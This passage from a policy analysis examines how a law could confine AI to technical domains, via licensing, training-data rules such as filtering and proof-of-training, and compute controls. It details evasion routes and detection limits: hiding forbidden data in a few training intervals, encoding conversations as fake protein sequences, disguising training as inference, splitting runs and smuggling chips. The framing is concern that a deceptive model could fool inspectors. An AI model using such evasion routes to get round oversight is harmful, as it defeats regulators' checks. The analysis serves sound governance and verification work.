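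Licensing also tends to favor large firms. If an assessment cost $500,000, an invented figure, that would be 50 cents per user for a service with a million users but $50 per user for one with 10,000. Governments can pay for shared testing facilities, and the Chinese Measures encourage providers to use a government-backed sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new services. Regulators can also ask for less evidence from services with few users, but a small companion app may be more dangerous to each of its users than a large assistant, and the number of users doesn't measure that danger. In China, the early effect, if anything, favored small firms, because the giants withdrew their AI characters while small apps carried on. But ByteDance had another app ready for its users, which few start-ups could have managed.

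Foreign services are the hardest to control. Latham & Watkins note that the Chinese Measures do not mention foreign providers and think they are unlikely to apply to services run from abroad. A country could require app stores and payment companies to refuse unlicensed products, which would stop most casual users but not people who use a foreign website or download a model's weights and run them at home. A license can still protect most people even if determined users evade it, as pharmacy rules do despite illegal online sales. Partial coverage does much less to reduce the danger that STEM AI was meant to address, because a single sufficiently capable and deceptive system could do great damage from a country that does not require a license.

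## Restricting training data

A rule about training data limits what a model learns, so unlike a license, it still has an effect where the law doesn't apply. A model that never learned how people think lacks that knowledge wherever it is used and whatever it is called. Hubinger's STEM AI also relied on choosing the training data, so this lever comes closest to the safety aim. But nobody has shown how much knowledge of people a technical dataset leaves out.

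### Permitted and forbidden sources

A legislature could permit training only on listed sources, such as protein databases, weather measurements and libraries of formal proofs. Or it could list forbidden material, such as novels, private messages, forum discussions and advertising, and permit the rest.

A list of permitted sources is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden material. A regulator could publish a digital fingerprint of each approved dataset (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and an inspector could check the developer's files against it. Under a list of forbidden material, somebody has to classify every document, and a developer has an incentive to do so leniently. For example, it could relabel customer-support chats as "technical documentation". However, scientists produce new data every day, and under a permitted list a laboratory would need approval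 before training on its own measurements.

Either rule would have to cover fine-tuning, human feedback and any earlier model whose weights the developer started from. Otherwise, a firm could comply by fine-tuning a chatbot on approved proofs.

Meta built something close to a permitted-list model in 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained on 106 billion tokens, 83 percent of them from scientific papers and 7 percent from code. Most of the rest came from reference works and databases, and about 1 percent of the total came from filtered web pages. The model did well on technical tests for its time, scoring 20.4 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8 percent for a general model more than four times its size.

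Galactica's narrow training data did not, however, produce a narrow system. It also beat two large general-purpose models on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks, and it picked up social stereotypes. Taylor and colleagues used a test that pairs more and less stereotyped sentences, where a model with no preference would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, closer to 50 than two general models, which scored 67.2 and 69.5, but it did worse than both on stereotypes about age. The web pages in its training data may account for some of this, but Galactica evidently still learned something about how people regard one another from data made up mostly of papers.

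### Removing dangerous biology

The best experiments on data filtering concern hazards much narrower than human behavior. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models with little knowledge of biological threats. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the filtering.

The strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on risky biology. This removed between 8 and 9.5 percent of documents, depending on the stage of training. In tests the filter caught about 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but it also removed a great deal of harmless biology. A more careful version sent suspicious documents to a second program for review, and even this version added less than 1 percent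 to the training computation.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43% | 35% |
| Biothreat questions, each answer scored separately | 36% | 24% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 45% | 43% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would give a score of about 25 percent on the biothreat questions. The filter therefore removed nearly all the measurable knowledge on one version of the test and somewhat less than half on the other, with little loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can use hints in multiple-choice options, so the separately scored version may be the fairer measure. But these were weak models, and they took only written tests.

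More importantly, the filtered models were hard to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression methods but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models at all.

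This protection is strong by the standards of the field, but it is cheap to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data is scarce, since the biothreat datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That scarcity would not help a technical-domain mandate, because anyone who wants to teach a model about people can find novels, interviews and arguments online for free.

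The filter also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about a paper when they were given its abstract. A technical model deployed in an office would similarly read emails, complaints and meeting notes, and could use them to predict the behavior of the people who wrote them, if it had learned enough to interpret them.

### Medicine and viruses

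Rathi and Radford (2026) later improved the filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep the rest of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering as an equivalent loss of compute. Their largest model trained with medical words hidden predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The models trained with individual words hidden scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse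 in other subjects.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which helps a regulator worried about larger models. But a large filtered model may still know more than a small unfiltered one. If the factors stayed the same for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the top of Aguirre's range for early 2025, word-level filtering would leave a model with the medical ability of an unfiltered run of about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Document-level filtering would leave it with the ability of an unfiltered run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far above the threshold. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and their trend suggests that the factors would grow, but the choice of filter could clearly determine whether a large model is still competent in medicine.

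Developers of biological models already filter training data voluntarily. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Another team excluded many viral proteins from the training data for ESM3-open. Maiwald and colleagues tested how durable this filtering is by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

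Removing one species at a time is weaker still. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a genome model on several related viruses while withholding one. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single advanced chip, the model predicted the withheld species as accurately as it predicted a comparison set of other DNA. The related viruses were similar enough to the withheld one for the model to learn from them instead.

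### Why human behavior is harder to remove

A blocklist can filter virology out of training data because few ordinary documents contain words like "phlebovirus". A blocklist for human behavior would need words like "want", "think" and "sorry", and dropping every document that contained two of them would remove nearly all prose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but works less well for *propensities*, which are tendencies such as producing abusive text. When other researchers filtered out toxic writing, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it.

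Human modeling falls between these cases. The findings of a psychology experiment are precise knowledge, and a filter could remove most descriptions of them. But guessing what a reader will find convincing is a general skill that a model can practice on almost any text one person wrote for another.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on filtering out a diffuse subject. The researchers removed discussion of AI from the training data of models the same size as O'Brien's, using a filter that flagged 9.3 percent of the data. They then asked the models to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in thousands of imagined situations. The unfiltered model chose badly 45 percent of the time and the filtered one 31 percent. Without any filtering, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, amounting to about 1 percent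 of the data, reduced the figure to 9 percent. Filtering therefore had a partial effect, smaller than that of adding good examples. The experiment measured the models' choices rather than their abilities, so it provides little evidence on whether a similar filter would make them worse at predicting people.

Filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the best program for spotting medical words mislabeled about 11 percent of them, judged against the reference labels, and adding slightly more errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but this somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. Labeling can be harder in subjects that lack medicine's recognizable vocabulary. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether "the reviewer will object that the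 sample is small" is a sentence about statistics or about reviewers.

The main objection to restricting training data is the leakage argument. People write technical material for other people, so it reflects how people think. A textbook includes a warning that students often forget to carry the minus sign. A programmer leaves a comment asking colleagues not to touch a function because the client complained last time. Researchers writing a paper anticipate objections, flatter a rival and make a modest result sound important. A model that predicts such text well has to learn something about beliefs, mistakes and motives, even if the developer never trains it on novels or chats.

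Models can learn a surprising amount from small traces of a subject in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional French phrases, yet researchers could still get basic French out of it. *ViroBench* (2026) reports a similar result in biology, where a genome model that had seen no viral sequences still classified viruses well. The suggested explanation is that the model had seen remnants of ancient viruses in the genomes of animals and other hosts, which were part of its permitted data. Textbooks and code may similarly contain traces of information about people, from which a model trained only on technical data could learn.

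The best reply is that less human material may still mean weaker human modeling. GPT-2's French was basic, and Galactica's stereotypes were milder overall than those of the general models. Rathi and Radford's document filter missed a lot of medical text but still set the model back by a factor of 30. Deceiving a trained inspector over several weeks probably takes far more knowledge of people than noticing that students forget minus signs, and a model with only the simpler kind of knowledge might be much easier to catch.

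How much this helps depends on how much human modeling successful deception requires, which nobody knows. The argument also weakens as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. A permitted list limited to measurements, molecular structures and formal proofs without comments would let through very little information about people. If the list also included ordinary scientific prose, a regulator could reasonably expect a model to be worse at predicting people, but not unable to predict them.

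### Training on another model's output

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. An inspector might read a proof written by a chatbot, find nothing in it about people, and still not know whether the proof counts as technical data.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a "student" model on only the remaining number sequences. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more often. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code.

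The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, which matters a great deal to a regulator. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise describes a shared base model as necessary. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that imitating the teacher's numbers pushes the student in the same direction. In a different model, that direction means something else. When they compared Qwen and OLMo, a direction taken from one model reliably helped that model predict its own output, but the benefit carried over poorly to the other.

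The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared under LoRA but disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 to 20 percent when they differed. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but the company does not publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies there.

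Subliminal learning is therefore a minor worry for a technical model trained from scratch. The model could still learn about people from the English explanations in a chatbot's proofs, but probably not from hidden patterns in them. A technical model that started from the chatbot's weights would already have broken the rule, because those weights were trained on human writing.

A hard case for a data rule is a firm that makes two copies of a permitted model, fine-tunes one on private conversations and trains the other on proofs written by the first. Because the copies share a starting point, traits could pass between them even though every line of the new data would look technical. The known examples involve preferences and other simple traits rather than a broad understanding of people. Blank and colleagues also found that traits barely represented in a model did not transfer, which suggests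 that a student with little knowledge of people would gain little. A data rule could deal with most of the problem by requiring developers to record which model wrote each synthetic dataset and what that model had trained on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a possible further check, which identifies such traits from changes in the student's weights without seeing the training data.

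### Public summaries

Two existing laws make developers describe their training data in public. Neither restricts what they use.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for it. The provider names the large public datasets it used and the websites it scraped most heavily, generally the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. It also states whether it used licensed data, its customers' data or text from other models. The provider reports the quantity of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

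Such a summary could help a regulator enforce a data rule. If it lists a large discussion forum, the model was plainly not trained on technical data alone. A summary that lists only scientific sources is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the forbidden text may have come from smaller websites, and a developer could add hundreds of billions of tokens of conversation without leaving the template's middle size range. The template asks for a description of the data, not the files, so an official can check that the provider completed it but not that it is true. The duty does not cover narrow models, although a mandate would need evidence about them too.

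California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians, including many that are too narrow for the EU's rule to cover. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. They must publish a new summary after substantial changes, including fine-tuning, and this would help expose a technical model that had been turned into a companion.

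AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose whether the data include personal information, but a regulator enforcing a technical-domain mandate would need to know how much the data teach a model about how people think. A novel teaches a great deal about jealousy without containing personal information in the legal sense, while a table of names and addresses is full of personal information and teaches almost nothing about how anyone thinks. AB 2013 requires no supporting evidence and sets no penalty of its own, so its main value to a regulator is that if a developer lies in its summary, the lie is on record.

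### Proof of training data

Computer scientists have looked for ways to check such claims. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure by which a developer can convince an outside verifier that a given dataset produced a given set of weights. It builds on earlier methods for proving who had trained a model. In outline, it works as follows:

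1. The developer commits to random starting weights and to the order of the training data.
2. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. Afterward the developer gives the verifier a *training transcript*, consisting of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint with the claimed data, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.
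5. The verifier looks for signs, across all the intervals, that the model really had just trained on the claimed data.

The commitment at the start prevents a developer from hiding earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on approved data. Without a check on the starting weights, the developer could disclose only the second stage and claim that the partly trained model was a random starting point. For a technical-domain mandate, this is the most important fraud to prevent, because it is how a developer would pass off a chatbot as a theorem prover. The commitment also makes it much harder to invent a harmless dataset afterward that leads to the same weights.

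Repeating the training is the most reliable test, but a regulator that repeated every run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Chips also introduce tiny variations, so the verifier has to accept results that are close rather than identical, and small deviations can pass as noise.

The check across all intervals is cheaper, and it relies on a habit of neural networks. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text d, Choi and colleagues measure

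memorization of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The figure should jump at the checkpoint that follows the interval in which the developer claims to have used d. If it doesn't, the developer probably skipped that text or made up the checkpoint. In experiments on GPT-2 and on the Pythia family of small language models, the jump appeared where it should. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run.

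A developer subject to a mandate would be more tempted to add secret text than to leave out text it claimed to use, and additions are harder to catch this way. If the developer trained on everything it declared plus some private conversations, the declared text would still produce its jumps. The verifier would then depend mostly on repeating the right interval. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models, which would be only 0.3 percent of a dataset the size of Galactica's. If the developer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and put the forbidden text into three, a verifier who repeated ten intervals at random would have about a 3 percent chance of hitting one. The verifier could also look for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, but a patient developer would spread the text thinly to avoid them.

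Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points, and that nobody has proved the methods secure against new attacks. Exact cryptographic proofs exist in principle, but in 2023 they were far too slow for large models. Records made by the chips might eventually make a training transcript harder to forge.

The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the verifier to protect them, and leave confidentiality to later work. A government could instead send inspectors to review the material on the developer's premises. Developers would still resist, and they would have no need to forge a transcript if they could decline to produce one.

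A valid transcript also covers only one set of weights. The regulator would have to check that the product on sale uses those weights, and the developer could still fine-tune a private copy on conversations the next day. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. They present this as an advantage because a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Under a technical-domain mandate, a developer could use the same method to keep a complete model for itself without training a second one from scratch.

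## Conditions tied to computing power

Rules tied to computing power regulate the specialized chips used to train large models. A developer can keep a forbidden dataset on a single disk, but it needs a great many of these chips to train a large model on that data. The chips fill buildings, draw a lot of power and come from a few factories, so a government can find them much more easily than it can find a file. However, it is difficult to use such rules to restrict AI to technical domains, because chips do the same arithmetic whatever the model is learning about.

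### Why computing power is easy to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) compares the resources that AI developers need by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. High-end AI chips do well on both, whereas datasets and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips at the factory and follow them to the data centers. Chips already in use are harder to track because there are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central register.

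Computing power is also countable, in two ways. One starts from the model and uses the European Commission's approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A thousand of them running for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed do about 10²⁴ FLOP. A cloud company's bills show the number of chips and the hours, so a regulator can compare them with the developer's account of its model. If the two totals differ widely, either one account is wrong or the chips did something that the developer left out.

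### A protein model and a language model

The largest version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, used about as much training compute as the largest version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023.

| | ESM3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned from | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Public text, mostly from the internet |
| Parameters | 98 billion | 70 billion |
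| Tokens processed in training | About 1.8 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

A limit on training compute cannot block Llama 2 without also blocking ESM3, which used more compute. Both models are well above the European Commission's criterion of 10²³ FLOP. Chips do the same arithmetic whether a token stands for an amino acid or a piece of text.

Even as a measure of size, the formula gives too low a figure if it leaves out repeated tokens. ESM3's dataset contained only 771 billion distinct tokens, while the figure of 1.8 trillion, worked out from the compute, includes repeats. A regulator who used the 771 billion would get 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the true figure.

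### A lower threshold for some kinds of data

A legislature could make a computing threshold depend on subject matter by setting different thresholds for different kinds of training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, did this for biology. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, developers had to tell the government about their training plans and disclose the results of safety tests, but the order did not prescribe particular tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how well the split threshold worked.

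The order was stricter on the technical model. ESM3 exceeded its threshold more than tenfold, while Llama 2 used less than a hundredth of the computing power set by the general threshold. That made sense for an order concerned with engineered diseases. A technical-domain mandate would do the reverse, setting a low threshold for models that learn from human writing and a high one, or none, for models that learn from proteins or weather.

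"Primarily" is the weak word in the order's definition. If a mandate copied it, a developer could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on a mixture of 51 percent simulated physics and 49 percent private conversations, and the model would count as technical, even though training on the conversations alone would have used almost six times Llama 2's entire training compute.

Drafters could instead limit only the compute spent on human writing, which is roughly 6 × P × H, where P is the number of parameters and H is the number of tokens written by people. This would stop the trick with mixtures, but it would favor small models. Under a limit of 10²² FLOP, a model with 98 billion parameters could be trained on only about 17 billion tokens of human writing, while one with a billion parameters could be trained on 1.7 trillion, which is plenty for a companion chatbot. A mandate would therefore need to limit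 the number of human-written tokens, and inspectors would again have to check datasets.

### Access for declared technical work

A government could also restrict large clusters of chips to work that customers have declared technical. Cloud companies would do most of the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals, modeled on anti-money-laundering rules, under which a cloud company would establish each customer's identity, owners and purpose for the computing. The company could also track each customer's total chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at anyone's code.

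This definition also relies on a stated purpose, but there is better evidence for it than for a product label. The customer declares the purpose before training, another company holds the usage records, and a customer caught lying can lose access to the chips immediately. Cloud companies already suspend accounts for other reasons.

The arrangement depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models in its own data centers, so it would be checking its own declaration. The method doesn't cover chips that a developer owns. A customer turned away by one cloud company can also try another. And the cloud company can't tell from chip-hours whether a customer who declared a protein model is actually training one.

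### Chips that run only approved models

The most ambitious proposal puts the rule into the hardware. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would refuse to run work that breaks a rule. A version for approved models might work like this:

1. A regulator examines a model and signs a digital fingerprint of its weights.
2. When a chip starts, a feature called secure boot ensures that it loads only approved system software.
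3. The software computes the fingerprint of any weights that a user loads and looks for the regulator's signature.
4. If there is no valid signature, the chip refuses to run the model or slows down drastically. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose license has expired falls to 1 percent of its normal performance.

A chip that runs only models with approved fingerprints would cover even models that a developer never releases, since the check would apply to staff as well as customers. Fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprint, so an altered copy would need a new approval. Training is harder to control because the weights change at every step, so no fingerprint stays valid. The regulator would have to approve the training code and data instead. The chip would also only enforce an earlier decision about whether a model is technical, and it is difficult to define "technical" and test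 for it.

The hardware is not ready either. Baker and colleagues list similar security features that have failed, including one from Intel that had a high security certification but was broken by a graduate student with a laptop. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing just the nearly 4 million data-center chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Whoever controls the signatures could also shut down a hospital's computers by mistake or deliberately disable a critic's. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

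### Checking a declaration

A company might declare that it spent 60 days training a protein model on 1,000 H100 chips. Baker and colleagues split the verification of such a claim into four checks, and a company that cheats needs to defeat only the weakest one.

The main way to check whether the declared training produced a model's weights is to repeat random segments of the training run, as in the procedure of Choi and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the company's code. A regulator would have to build such a data center or find one that developers accept.

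To check whether the declared work is permitted, an inspector has to look at the data, which a dishonest company may have disguised. Proteins use 20 standard amino acids, each with its own letter, so there are 400 possible pairs, more than enough to encode every letter and punctuation mark in English. A company could encode its private conversations as "proteins" and train on them. Baker and colleagues suggest several tests that might expose this. An inspector could compare how often each letter appears with the frequencies in real proteins, trace a sample of the data to a public database, or see how well a model trained on genuine proteins predicts the data. They regard these tests as supplements, since someone who knows a test can design data to pass it.

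Inspectors would also need to check whether the chips did anything besides train the declared model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 chips could do about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days. If the declared model took 1.07 × 10²⁴, about half of the capacity is unexplained, enough to train Llama 2. The company may reply that its code was inefficient and reached only 21 percent of peak speed. That could well be true, because utilization varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task and the programming. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate what an efficient run would need and, where necessary, help honest companies reach that efficiency.

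Even very good accounting would miss a small addition. Training a 98-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of conversation, as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01 percent of the capacity in this example. A pure protein model might learn almost nothing about people from so little text, but the text could matter more for a model already trained on scientific prose.

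Inspectors can check whether a company has undeclared chips by counting the chips at declared sites, installing cameras and comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centers, which can look like other industrial buildings from above.

Baker and colleagues group the possible evidence into six layers, each of which could in principle support all four checks. The last column below applies their scheme to a technical-domain mandate.

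| Layer | Evidence | Could it reveal the subject matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that ran | Yes, if nobody can tamper with the chips |
| Devices on the network | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Partly, if the inspector can decrypt them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, temperature and similar readings | No, unless inspectors also examine the declared data |
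| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to talk |
| Interviews | Answers to inspectors' questions | Yes, if staff cannot keep up a false story |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants and intercepted messages | Sometimes |

The enforcement layers that rely on people suit this kind of mandate unusually well, because programmers and data engineers know whether they are working with proteins or with conversations. These layers also need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed more than 1,200 to Gemini, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. A firm could still confine the forbidden work to a small, loyal team, and automation is reducing the number of people it needs.

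### What power readings can show

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn about a chip's workload from its power draw alone. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less power while updating the weights at the end of each step.

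The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful disguise mixed small LoRA updates with decoy inference, and the program detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power raised detection to at least 98 percent. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method closer to checking a declaration. Kimpson recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in almost nine hours. But the recordings must contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that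 set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five simulated computing loads that imitate the rhythm of training without training a model. All the detection rules mistook each load for training at least 97 percent of the time.

None of these experiments tested for a model's subject, and power readings probably can't reveal it. A protein model and a language model can share an architecture, in which case they do nearly identical arithmetic. Kimpson's monitor could detect a company training a model on chips it had declared for inference, but would be unlikely to detect that the company had switched the training data from proteins to conversations.

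### What exists now

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the main ones and what each group would contribute to a technical-domain mandate.

| Readiness | Examples | Use for a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power meters, physical inspections, refusal of access, reports of large training runs | Shows who has computing power and how much they use |
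| Near term | Checks on customers' identity and purpose, chip registers, software that locates chips | Shows where the chips are and what customers have declared |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of what a chip ran, proof of training, off-switches in chips | Could show what a model learned from and block forbidden work |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval by several parties before a run starts | Could prevent a run that any party opposes |

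The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some are already becoming outdated. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether programs could recognize training that an operator was trying to hide, but several groups have since done so. Overall, the ratings are still bad for a mandate, because most of the tools that would reveal subject matter without requiring trust in the developer still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features in chips and another four years for the chips to spread. An effort that began now would be unlikely to finish before 2032.

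Physical inspection depends less on new technology than the other methods do. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that more access can often make up for missing technology. Like Baker and colleagues, they wrote mainly about treaties between rival powers, which are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their most valuable code. But a government enforcing a domestic law could order a company to open its files, as bank examiners do, without waiting for new chips.

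### Redesigned and smuggled chips

American export controls show how quickly a chipmaker can adapt to a numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks the company was offering the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

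A year after the first rule, the government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the limits on arithmetic. Nvidia responded with the H20, which does much less arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is good at inference but poor at training compared with other chips of its generation. This was threshold redesign, as with Japan's heavier cars, and it was legal. A computing-power rule therefore needs an agency that can revise its limits in weeks, or limits on features that a chipmaker cannot easily give up. The H20 also shows that a limit aimed at training can leave inference, which companion chatbots run on, almost unrestricted.

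Smugglers also evade the controls, though on an uncertain scale. Ansari quotes the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who says most assessments consider the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Even the low figure would be enough for a large training run. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Aguirre's range for the leading models of early 2025. A chip register would therefore have to track resale, repair and scrapping as well as the first sale, with surprise counts to detect registered chips that are missing.

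### Thresholds that wear out

A fixed threshold also weakens even when nobody is trying to evade it, because developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, the compute needed would halve six times in four years, and a run of 10²³ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the rule applying at the same level of ability, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by 64.

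Regulators of the most capable models face the opposite pressure, to raise their thresholds. As Ansari notes, the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ so that it still covers only the most advanced models. A technical-domain mandate could not do the same, because a model's ability to manipulate someone does not shrink when a rival builds a bigger one. Its threshold for human writing would have to keep falling until it covered university laboratories and then powerful home computers, where inspection is intrusive and expensive. Baker and colleagues accept that compute-based rules cannot indefinitely prevent an ability from spreading, and they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defenses.

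Developers can deliberately speed up the erosion of a compute threshold. A company could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, so it would rarely cross the threshold under a rule that counts each training run separately. A model's legal total should therefore include the compute used to train any earlier model it started from or learned from.

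### Work split among smaller clusters

A developer can also divide one large run into smaller jobs, much as bank customers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Ansari describes a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could in theory have been split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each, spread among several cloud companies. No single company would see anything unusual, so to detect the splitting, the companies would have to share their totals for each customer, including customers with the same owner. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that regulators could detect such splitting if every host could tell what kind of work its chips were doing.

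Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, but it is becoming more practical. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

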